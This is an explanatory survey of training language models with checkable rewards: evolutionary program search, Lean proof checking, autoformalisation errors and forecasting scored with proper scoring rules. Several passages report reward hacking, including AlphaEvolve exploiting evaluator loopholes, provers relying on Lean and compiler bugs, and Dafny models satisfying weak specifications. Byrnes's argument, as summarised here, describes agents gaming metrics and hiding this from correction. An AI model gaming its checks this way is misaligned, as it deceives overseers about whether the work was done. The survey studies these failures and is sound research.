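*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that models improved at mathematics, coding and science after training on other subjects, but improved little at logic, simulation and questions about tables. Its explanation is that mathematics, coding and science are common in the text base models learn from, so reinforcement learning on almost any subject may help a model use what it already knows about them. Models also improved less on harder benchmarks, such as AIME, than on easy ones.

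The claim that executable problems teach general reasoning is therefore only partly right. Practice on them can improve performance in subjects the model already knows well, but the gains vary with the model and the subject. The tests also use problems with definite answers, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the practice helps with an open-ended question like the congestion charge.

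### Searching for better solutions to open problems

Running code can also help when nobody knows the best answer, as long as a program can compare the candidate answers. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the rewrites that score well, without training the model.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaEvolve works. A person writes a scoring program, called the *evaluator*, and supplies a few simple programs to start from. AlphaEvolve gives some of the better programs to a language model, which writes altered versions. The evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the next round starts from the best ones.

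In most of the mathematical work, these programs search for a solution instead of writing one down directly. Each search starts from the best solution so far and has a time limit, say 100 seconds. One slow and expensive call to the language model can therefore lead to a fast search through millions of candidates.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Across 54 matrix sizes, it matched the best known result in 38 cases and improved on it in 14. A computer can easily verify such a method by expanding the algebra and comparing every entry with the definition of the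 product.

Other researchers soon extended the result. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives a version without complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives one that works in any number system that allows division by 2. That version needs 204 additions and other simple operations besides the 48 multiplications. A score that counts only multiplications ignores those operations, so a record score doesn't guarantee a faster program.

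### Loopholes in scoring programs

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several branches of mathematics. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. On one problem, running a small language model many times was the cheapest way to beat the published record, costing a few dollars in total. They think AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

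They also saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve raised its score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. A typical flaw was checking a condition at only finitely many points when it must hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator tests it at only 1,000 points, a function that dips below zero between those points will pass, and it may score better than any legitimate one. Some evaluators also relied on cheap language models for judgments, and AlphaEvolve exploited their mistakes.

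A correct evaluator can still guide a search poorly. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, the obvious score is the number of touching cylinders, but it gives no credit for near misses. A score based on the distances between the cylinders led to faster and more successful searches. Human advice also helped on one problem, where AlphaEvolve found much better constructions after the researchers told it what size was possible.

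Even a perfect evaluator can check only the cases it runs. One of the problems concerns a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the opposite side. A *Kakeya set* is a set of points that contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small it can be. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

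p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 13, this is 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. The previous best bound had the same first two terms, plus an error that could grow in proportion to p.

The evaluator had measured the construction for many large primes, but the claim covers infinitely many. Deep Think, another Google system, derived the formula and wrote a proof, which a third system, AlphaProof, turned into a form that a computer could check completely. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians had to check the argument by hand.

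## Formal proof and the Lean proof checker

Mathematicians had to check that argument by hand because proofs in ordinary mathematical prose leave many steps to the reader. A *formal proof* states every step in a language with fixed rules, so a program can check all of it. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its users have built Mathlib, a large library of definitions and proved theorems that new proofs can use.

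Lean replaces more of what Go's rules do than an answer key or a set of tests does. It rejects invalid steps, computes the exact result of each valid one, and can confirm a finished proof without needing a solution in advance. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean to adapt AlphaZero's method to mathematics.

### What the kernel checks

In Lean, a statement is a *type* and a proof of it is an object of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A function that takes a pair and swaps its halves therefore proves that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". Lean's *kernel*, the small program at its core, checks that the function has the required type.

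Writing such objects by hand is laborious, so people usually give Lean a series of *tactics*, short commands that build the object for them. After each tactic, Lean displays the *proof state*, which consists of the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. The same example takes four tactics:

1. "intro h" assumes "P and Q", names this assumption h, and leaves the goal "Q and P".
2. "constructor" splits that goal into two goals, Q and P.
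3. "exact h.2" proves Q from the second half of h.
4. "exact h.1" proves P from the first half.

The kernel then checks the finished object, so a faulty tactic can waste time but shouldn't be able to get a false theorem accepted.

### Proof as a one-player game

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof treats a proof state as a position and a tactic as a move.

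| | Go | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The board | The known facts and remaining goals |
| Move | A stone or a pass | A tactic, written as text |
| Legal moves | A short list | Any text that Lean can run as a valid step |
| End | Two passes | A complete proof, or the end of the time allowed |
| Reward | +1 or −1 for the result | −1 for each tactic |
| New problems | Games against itself | Statements translated from ordinary language |

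AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. Like AlphaGo Zero's, it produces suggested moves and an estimate of the outcome, which here is the number of steps the proof still needs. A tree search tries the suggested tactics in Lean, discards those that fail, and merges those that lead to the same state. It gives each tactic the value

Q = γⁿ⁻¹,

where n is the estimated number of steps to the end, counting this one, and γ is a constant below 1. A tactic that finishes the proof has a value of 1, and tactics that leave more to do have lower values. As in Go, the search adds a bonus for promising tactics that it has rarely tried.

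Unlike a Go program, AlphaProof has no opponent and doesn't have to commit to a move, so it keeps one tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier state. But a tactic such as "constructor" produces two goals that the program must both prove, which has no equivalent in Go. The search therefore works first on the goal that looks hardest. When a proof branches, only the longest branch counts towards the total reward, so the four-tactic proof above scores −3. This encourages the program to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

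AlphaProof learns only from attempts that end in a proof or a disproof. Lean also reports where a failed proof went wrong, which an answer key can't do. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) added this information to GRPO. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error get a better score than the faulty tactic and everything after it. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised the score of STP-Lean, an existing prover, from 56.7% to 59.2% on the high-school competition problems of the miniF2F benchmark. On the undergraduate problems of ProofNet, the score stayed at about 19%. The benefit may be limited because Lean accepts any valid step, even one that proves an irrelevant fact, just as the rules of Go allow a pointless move.

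### A million problems, 80 million statements

AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements to prove, because no single starting point leads to all of mathematics the way an empty board leads to every game of Go. People had written relatively few statements in Lean, so the researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate ordinary problems into Lean, a task known as *autoformalisation*.

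The researchers began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated into Lean. To improve the translator, they gave it problems that already had a correct Lean version and had AlphaProof try to prove that the new version was equivalent. If AlphaProof succeeded, the new version became a training example. During the project, the translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with multiple versions of each problem.

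Many of the translations were wrong. Experts judged 60% of the final translator's versions of 50 Olympiad problems correct (81% for algebra, 33% for combinatorics). The errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical claim. AlphaProof randomly attempted either a proof or a disproof of each statement, and Lean could check either one. A scheduling program favoured statements that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others. This kept the difficulty suitable, as an equally strong opponent does in self-play.

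Before AlphaProof began reinforcement learning, its network had trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and had imitated about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, so it didn't start from random play. The main reinforcement learning stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). Translating the practice problems took more computing, about 100,000 TPU-days.

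### Training on a single problem

If a problem is hard, AlphaProof can search for longer or train on the problem. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. For a claim about every whole number, one variant might cover only even numbers. A copy of the network then trains on the variants while continuing to attempt the original problem.

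The next table shows the share of problems solved in two test sets, one from past International Mathematical Olympiads and one from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The Olympiad set leaves out geometry because Mathlib didn't cover it well enough.

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
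| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much computing in the last row as in the first and solved about twice as many problems. Its success also depended on the subject. With the largest budget, it solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

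At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand as soon as the organisers released them. One combinatorics problem was so hard to express that the experts' first attempts failed. Several problems asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

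AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6, each after two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Human contestants have nine hours for all six problems, and only five of them solved Problem 6. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and the two systems together scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

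Other provers have since done better. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nearly 88% of a benchmark of Putnam problems. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research mathematics also requires inventing new ones. Lean can check a proof that uses a new concept, but it provides no reward for choosing an interesting one.

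### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Mistranslation matters when somebody wants to know whether the original claim is true. The kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check whether that statement matches what the person who posed the problem meant.

Subtraction often causes trouble. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one from another must give a natural number, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose a textbook asks for a proof that n² − 4n + 4 is at least 0 for every natural number n. The intended proof uses the fact that the expression equals (n − 2)². If the translator uses Lean's natural numbers throughout, a prover can ignore the expression and cite the fact that no natural number is below 0. The expression can also take a different value in Lean. For n = 1, Lean calculates 1 − 4 as 0 and adds 4, which gives 4 instead of 1.

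The same convention can make a true claim false. In ordinary arithmetic, (a − b) + b always equals a. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, so when a = 2 and b = 3, the expression equals 3 instead of 2, and the claim can't be proved.

Contradictory assumptions cause a different problem. Suppose a translator turns "n lies outside the range from 3 to 5" into "n < 3 and n > 5", when it should be "or". No number meets both conditions, but Lean will accept a proof that any such n equals one million. A proof of an implication is a function that turns a proof of the assumptions into a proof of the conclusion. If the assumptions contradict each other, the function never receives an input and never has to produce anything, so such a function exists for every conclusion. Mathematicians call a theorem with contradictory assumptions *vacuous*.

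Both faults occur in published benchmarks. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited 13 versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems, with more than 10,000 statements. Their programs produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of which were mechanically confirmed as faults, for example by a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions. These numbers aren't error rates, because the versions overlap and many warnings are harmless. One benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the confirmed faults, mostly because it declares statements as axioms, so a prover can prove them just by citing them.

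Spotting other faults requires an understanding of the mathematics. One exercise in ProofNet left out the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. In ProverBench, one original problem had two variables swapped in the solution to an equation, so even a perfect translation would have been wrong.

Such faults can push scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty statements that had been impossible to prove. One prover then solved three of them and another solved two. Success rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a version of ProofNet with its weakened statements repaired. They also describe how the program Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. The Lean version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and people noticed only after Aristotle found a trivial proof.

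Mistakes can also enter through the software around the kernel. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let the "apply?" tactic report success when the kernel had received no complete proof. At least three proofs claimed for the program DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Another tactic, "native_decide", relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and known compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements. Training that rewards accepted proofs will reinforce such shortcuts if the policy produces them. To guard against this, AlphaProof's designers ran every finished proof through the standard version of Lean and allowed only its three usual axioms.

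### Checking whether a statement is faithful

No program can decide in every case whether a formal statement matches a sentence in ordinary language, so this comparison needs a judge. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on research-level statements in which Lean accepted 61.8% of the best system's translations, but only 11.2% had the right meaning.

Simple programs can flag risky subtractions, possible divisions by zero and contradictory assumptions, but they can't detect a condition that the translator left out. If an expert has already written a correct version, a prover can test whether a new translation is equivalent to it, as AlphaProof did. This doesn't help with a new problem, which has no expert version to compare against.

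Language models can compare the two texts directly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems, chosen because people had already found errors in some of them. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so a reviewer would have had to check about four alarms for every real error.

More recent models do better on a related task. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents LeanTrail, which compares a mathematical paper with a Lean project based on it. A language model judges whether each Lean statement matches the paper. A separate program checks whether the proof is complete by searching it and everything it depends on for "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof. The model never sees the result of that check, so although it can misjudge what a statement means, it can't cause an unfinished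 proof to be reported as complete.

One mismatch they describe concerns the order of two phrases. The paper claimed that there is a constant that works for all sets and sizes, while the Lean version claimed that for every set and size there is a constant that works. The Lean version is much weaker because it allows a different constant in each case.

Venturim and colleagues tested LeanTrail on 98 definitions and theorems from three papers. It classified about 92% correctly with either of two models as the judge, but the types of mistake differed between the judges. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 17.9% of the items LeanTrail reported as fully formalised were not. With GPT-6 Sol, every such report was correct, but LeanTrail recognised only 52.4% of the items that were complete. These percentages are rough because the sample contained just seven complete items. GPT-6 Sol would probably be the safer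 judge for a reward, because it would reject some correct translations instead of rewarding wrong ones.

Another way to check a formal statement is to try to derive something absurd from it. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, used this and other checks when they translated a logic textbook into more than 85,000 lines of Lean. The checks still missed one error. The textbook has a rule that if a property is established for an arbitrary x, then everything has that property. The translation left out the condition that x must be arbitrary, and Lean accepted the definition even though it would have allowed someone to infer from one philosopher that everyone is a philosopher.

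An AI agent later tried repeatedly to prove a theorem that depended on this rule, but could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert can trace such a failure to its source and restore the missing condition. Altogether, experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of its main definitions, assumptions and theorems.

Training can also reward faithful translation directly if the problems already have correct Lean versions. Jana and colleagues' system gives a higher reward for an incomplete proof of the right theorem (0.50) than for a complete proof of the wrong one (0.30). This and other changes raised the share of passages that their model translated with the right meaning, given four attempts, from 15.7% to 36.7%.

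Even the largest projects still require comparing meanings. Jana and colleagues mention two prominent results of 2026: OpenAI's claimed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's last theorem. The formalisation took eleven days and six billion output tokens, and mathematicians supplied the statements to prove. Both companies reportedly used unreleased models, so outsiders can't repeat the process. Outsiders can still check any Lean proof that a company publishes, because the kernel's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

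How much a person still has to read depends on the theorem. Fermat's last theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and a mathematician can compare that with the few lines of Lean that state it. A formal statement about fluid flow would need definitions of a smooth solution, the starting conditions and the allowed forces. A mistake in any of these definitions could make the formal statement much easier to prove than the original problem.

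### Provable and true

A proof shows that a statement follows from axioms. If the axioms are true and the rules of inference are sound, every provable statement is true. However, Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent system covers basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in it. This applies to Lean too. It is debatable whether some other statements have a truth value at all. For example, the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers.

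Limited time matters far more in practice. When AlphaProof finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the search may have missed one that exists, or the statement may be impossible to settle from Lean's axioms. The question stays open, whereas every finished game of Go has a result. Training therefore needs a rule for what reward to give after an unsuccessful search.

### Votes propose and proofs decide

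*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to train a model, without an answer key, to solve mathematics problems in ordinary language. The model writes eight responses to each problem, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate. Other models translate the problem and the candidate into Lean and search for a proof. If they find one, responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Checking only one answer per problem takes less computation than trying to prove them all.

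If the search finds no proof, the reward depends on how much the minority answers agree with one another. Let α be the share of responses that gave the most common answer. For each minority response i, let zᵢ be the share of the other minority responses that gave the same answer, and let z̄ be the average of these values. Minority response i gets α(zᵢ − z̄), and each majority response gets −0.01α. Adding 0.01α² to every reward makes the rewards sum to zero.

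Suppose five responses answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 20.

| Answer | Reward if Lean proves 12 | Reward without a proof | GRPO advantage without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (five responses) | 1 | −0.002 | −0.03 |
| 15 (two responses) | 0 | 0.108 | +1.20 |
| 20 (one response) | 0 | −0.204 | −2.26 |

Without a proof, training hardly changes the policy's tendency to answer 12, but it pushes the policy towards 15, which nobody has verified either. Chen and colleagues multiply by α so that a stronger unverified consensus leads to a stronger correction, but GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels most of that effect.

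Errors in translation also affect the reward, so the Lean pipeline can accept a wrong answer even though it requires a proof. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. It accepted 88.0% of all right answers, and for the 12% it failed to confirm, training favours some other answer. A language model acting as judge accepted more of the right answers (96.1%), but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were right.

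The trained models still did about as well as models trained with a correct answer key. The table gives average percentage scores over nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code and general tasks.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote alone | JURY-RL | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.95 | 32.64 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01 | 30.92 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
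| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 41.42 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

Chen and colleagues also tested a version of JURY-RL that rewards the majority answer when Lean finds no proof. Since a successful proof also leads to a reward for the majority answer, this version should give the same rewards as majority voting alone. Yet with Qwen2.5-7B it scored 34.16, more than 7 points below majority voting. Chance differences between training runs or an implementation detail may explain the gap. JURY-RL's own advantage over majority voting is smaller than this gap, between 1 and 3 points, so confirming it would require repeated runs.

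### Formal reasoning outside mathematics

Software is the largest field outside mathematics in which people use formal proof. According to Tan, Amazon has a formal specification in Lean of Cedar, a language for controlling who may access what. Published software verification projects often needed three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, and large ones have taken experts years.

Tan used reinforcement learning to train models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. In the first experiment, the average reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting weak specifications. For example, if a specification for a sorting program required only that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would meet it. As with the formal specifications for software patches, the usefulness of a proof depended on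 what the specification required. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

Parts of other fields also suit formal proof. A tax rule that depends on income, dates and the number of children can be written as a formal definition, and a program could then prove that no family loses money by earning one pound more. A law that requires "reasonable care" is harder to formalize, because a translator would have to replace the phrase with a precise test, and lawyers could disagree about that test as much as about the phrase.

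Most everyday reasoning isn't deductive. A doctor's observations make a diagnosis likely without guaranteeing it. Lean could check the probability calculation, but the probabilities have to come from studies of patients. For the congestion charge, Lean could confirm that a recommendation follows from stated forecasts and weights, but not that the forecasts or weights are right. Language models can grade arguments in ordinary language, which avoids translating them into Lean but gives up the kernel's guarantee.

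## Forecasts and experiments judged by the world

People can check a language model's forecasts against what later happens. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing this month, nobody knows the result when the model answers, but anyone can look it up next month.

### Rewards from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton propose basing much more of AI training on results of this kind. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

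Silver and Sutton object to *human prejudgement*, in which an expert rates a model's advice before anyone has tried it. A model trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the raters underestimate. They would replace the ratings with *grounded rewards*, which measure what happened after the model acted. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty.

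They argue that an agent will keep repeating its inherited assumptions if it never tests them. They write that an agent trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem in theistic terms. People moved past such ideas by running experiments and revising their principles.

To handle many different goals, Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit each user. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then help correct the choice over time. The essay only sketches this idea and reports no experiment. Silver has a commercial interest in it. *Era of Experience* (2026), an article on a personal website, reports that he has left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, with initial funding of around one billion dollars.

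### Somebody still chooses the measurement

A congestion charge affects traffic, air quality and shop takings, but somebody has to choose which of these to reward. Even a grounded reward can contain prejudgement. For example, people write and mark Spanish exams, so an exam result depends on their opinion of what a learner should know.

A model may find a way to raise any measurement without achieving the goal. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes points out that an agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner, and one rewarded for positive feedback could pressure the user. He argues that combining signals doesn't help if every available combination rewards some harmful behaviour.

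Silver and Sutton anticipate this objection and reply that people could correct a bad reward gradually, just as they change each other's targets when they notice someone gaming them. They admit this doesn't guarantee success. Byrnes agrees that such corrections work today but expects them to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and hide what it is doing.

His worst cases assume an agent far more capable than present ones, but the measurement problem doesn't depend on that assumption. People can correct a fault only if they notice it. It is easy to notice that a step counter has been shaken, but hard to notice that a training plan which improves every number this year will damage the user's knees in ten years.

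Forecasting avoids some of this difficulty. The model only has to state a probability, and the reward measures how close that probability came to what happened. Designers still choose the questions, but they can choose a score that doesn't encourage exaggeration.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Let p be the probability a forecaster gives to an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is

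(p − y)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

Suppose the true probability is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. For any true probability q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

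The second term disappears only when p equals q, so the best strategy is to report exactly what one believes. A score with this property is called a *strictly proper scoring rule*. Many natural scores don't have it. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, the average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

The first term, q(1 − q), is the penalty due to chance. Even a perfect forecaster incurs it, so a score of 0.21 could reflect excellent forecasts of unpredictable events or poor forecasts of predictable ones. Research can sometimes reduce what looks like chance. Suppose an hour of reading would show whether the probability is really 0.5 or 0.9, and both are equally likely beforehand. Doing the reading lowers the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.17, so the score rewards research as well as honest reporting.

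Another strictly proper rule, the *log score*, gives a reward of log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score, whose penalty never exceeds 1. The log penalty grows without limit as the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome approaches zero.

Researchers also measure *calibration*. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Expected calibration error* sorts forecasts into groups by probability and averages the gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Calibration alone isn't enough, because someone who gives every event a probability equal to the overall frequency can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

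### Hiding the future from the model

Waiting for events is slow, so most experiments use past events and try to hide the results from the model. For *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they chose a random date while betting was open and gave the model only news headlines from before that date. The model wrote its reasoning and a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score.

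Information about the future can leak into such an experiment in several ways. Search engines sometimes misdate articles, so the researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to look for headlines that revealed later information and removed the affected questions from the test. They also made sure that every test forecast came later than the last result in the training data.

A less obvious leak comes from how questions are selected. "Will the minister resign by December?" can be settled in July only if the minister resigns. A set of questions settled by July therefore has too many yes answers, and a model could exploit that pattern. Turtel and colleagues limited the test to questions whose scheduled closing date had already passed when they built the dataset. They also trained the model on each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes made the model memorize the outcomes.

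*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, needed no existing market. It used news articles published up to a chosen date to generate questions about what would happen next. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read later articles to determine the answers. This *resolver* never saw the forecasts, so the policy couldn't earn a reward by persuading it. The resolver's mistakes added noise to the training but gave the policy nothing to exploit directly.

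The researchers state that every training event was settled after the base model's knowledge cutoff. This is hard for outsiders to verify. Alibaba released the base model, Qwen3-32B, in April 2025, after the training forecasts, which were dated from July 2024 to January 2025.

### How GRPO can encourage overconfidence

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if the training update preserves the size of the rewards. GRPO doesn't, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. The effect is easiest to see when the true probability is 0.7 and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9.

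| | Event happens (70% of cases) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty for 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Brier penalty for 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Advantage of 0.9 without the division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of 0.9 with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the occasional large loss outweighs the frequent small gains, so training discourages the exaggerated forecast. The division makes all gains and losses the same size, and because the forecast of 0.9 is closer to the outcome 70% of the time, training favours it.

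The 2025 experiment showed this tendency. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. The model gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference that day. When the researchers removed the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. They reduced both problems by adding penalties for such text and for forecasts without an explanation.

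Their best results came from ReMax, another method that subtracts a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. *Future-as-Label* subtracts the group average and also leaves out the division.

### Results on past events

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model and tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. For the ReMax result below, they added about 100,000 automatically generated training questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question.

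| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The advantage over o1 was statistically significant but is less certain, because the trained model had the benefit of combining several forecasts. An earlier version, trained with ReMax on only the 10,000 real questions, scored 0.199, almost the same as o1.

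The researchers also simulated a one-share bet on every question, adding a cent to each price for trading costs. The trained model would have earned $52 on bets costing $433, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, which implied nearly even odds. The model's forecasts evidently contained some information that the prices lacked, though a simulation can't show whether larger real bets would have moved the prices against the model.

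The 2026 experiment used 5,120 generated questions and rewarded the model with the log score. The researchers then tested the model on another 500 generated questions and on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting website Metaculus.

| Model | Metaculus: Brier | Metaculus: calibration error | Own questions: Brier | Own questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
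| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is seven times as large. Turtel and colleagues emphasise the 27% improvement in Brier score on Metaculus, but the improvement on their own questions was about 19%.

The starting point was very weak, since a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Much of the gain could also come from better calibration. An average gap of 0.22 between stated probabilities and actual frequencies adds roughly 0.05 or more to the Brier score, and the total improvement on Metaculus was 0.068. Learning to be less certain is useful, but more modest than learning how elections or companies work.

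People with a stake in the method ran both experiments. Three of the 2025 paper's five authors and all four of the 2026 paper's authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated the extra questions. The company has published the 2026 data and model, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

### Training on tomorrow's events

The surest way to prevent leaks is to ask about things that haven't happened yet. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a training environment that does this every day:

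1. Software collects possible events from 72 websites and turns them into about 2,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range.
2. Language models remove questions that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to settle from public evidence. The system then selects 500 that cover a balanced mix of subjects.
3. At 20:00, the policy searches the web at least once for each question and gives a probability. The system stores everything the policy did.
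4. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the results, adds the negative Brier scores to the stored attempts and updates the policy.

Unlike the models in the earlier experiments, which received their headlines ready-made, this policy also learns what to search for.

Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose and calibration error fell from version to version. On a separate five-day test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, all three models improved and in some cases beat GPT-5.4 with web search. The researchers work at Chinese universities and a research academy in Beijing, and list no company affiliation.

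The system discards a question if it can't find the result at the scheduled time. Over five days, this happened to an average of 35.65% of questions, because sources published late or events were postponed. Discarding so many could waste effort and distort the training. If websites report an agreement on the day it is signed but publish nothing when talks continue, too many of the remaining questions will have the answer yes.

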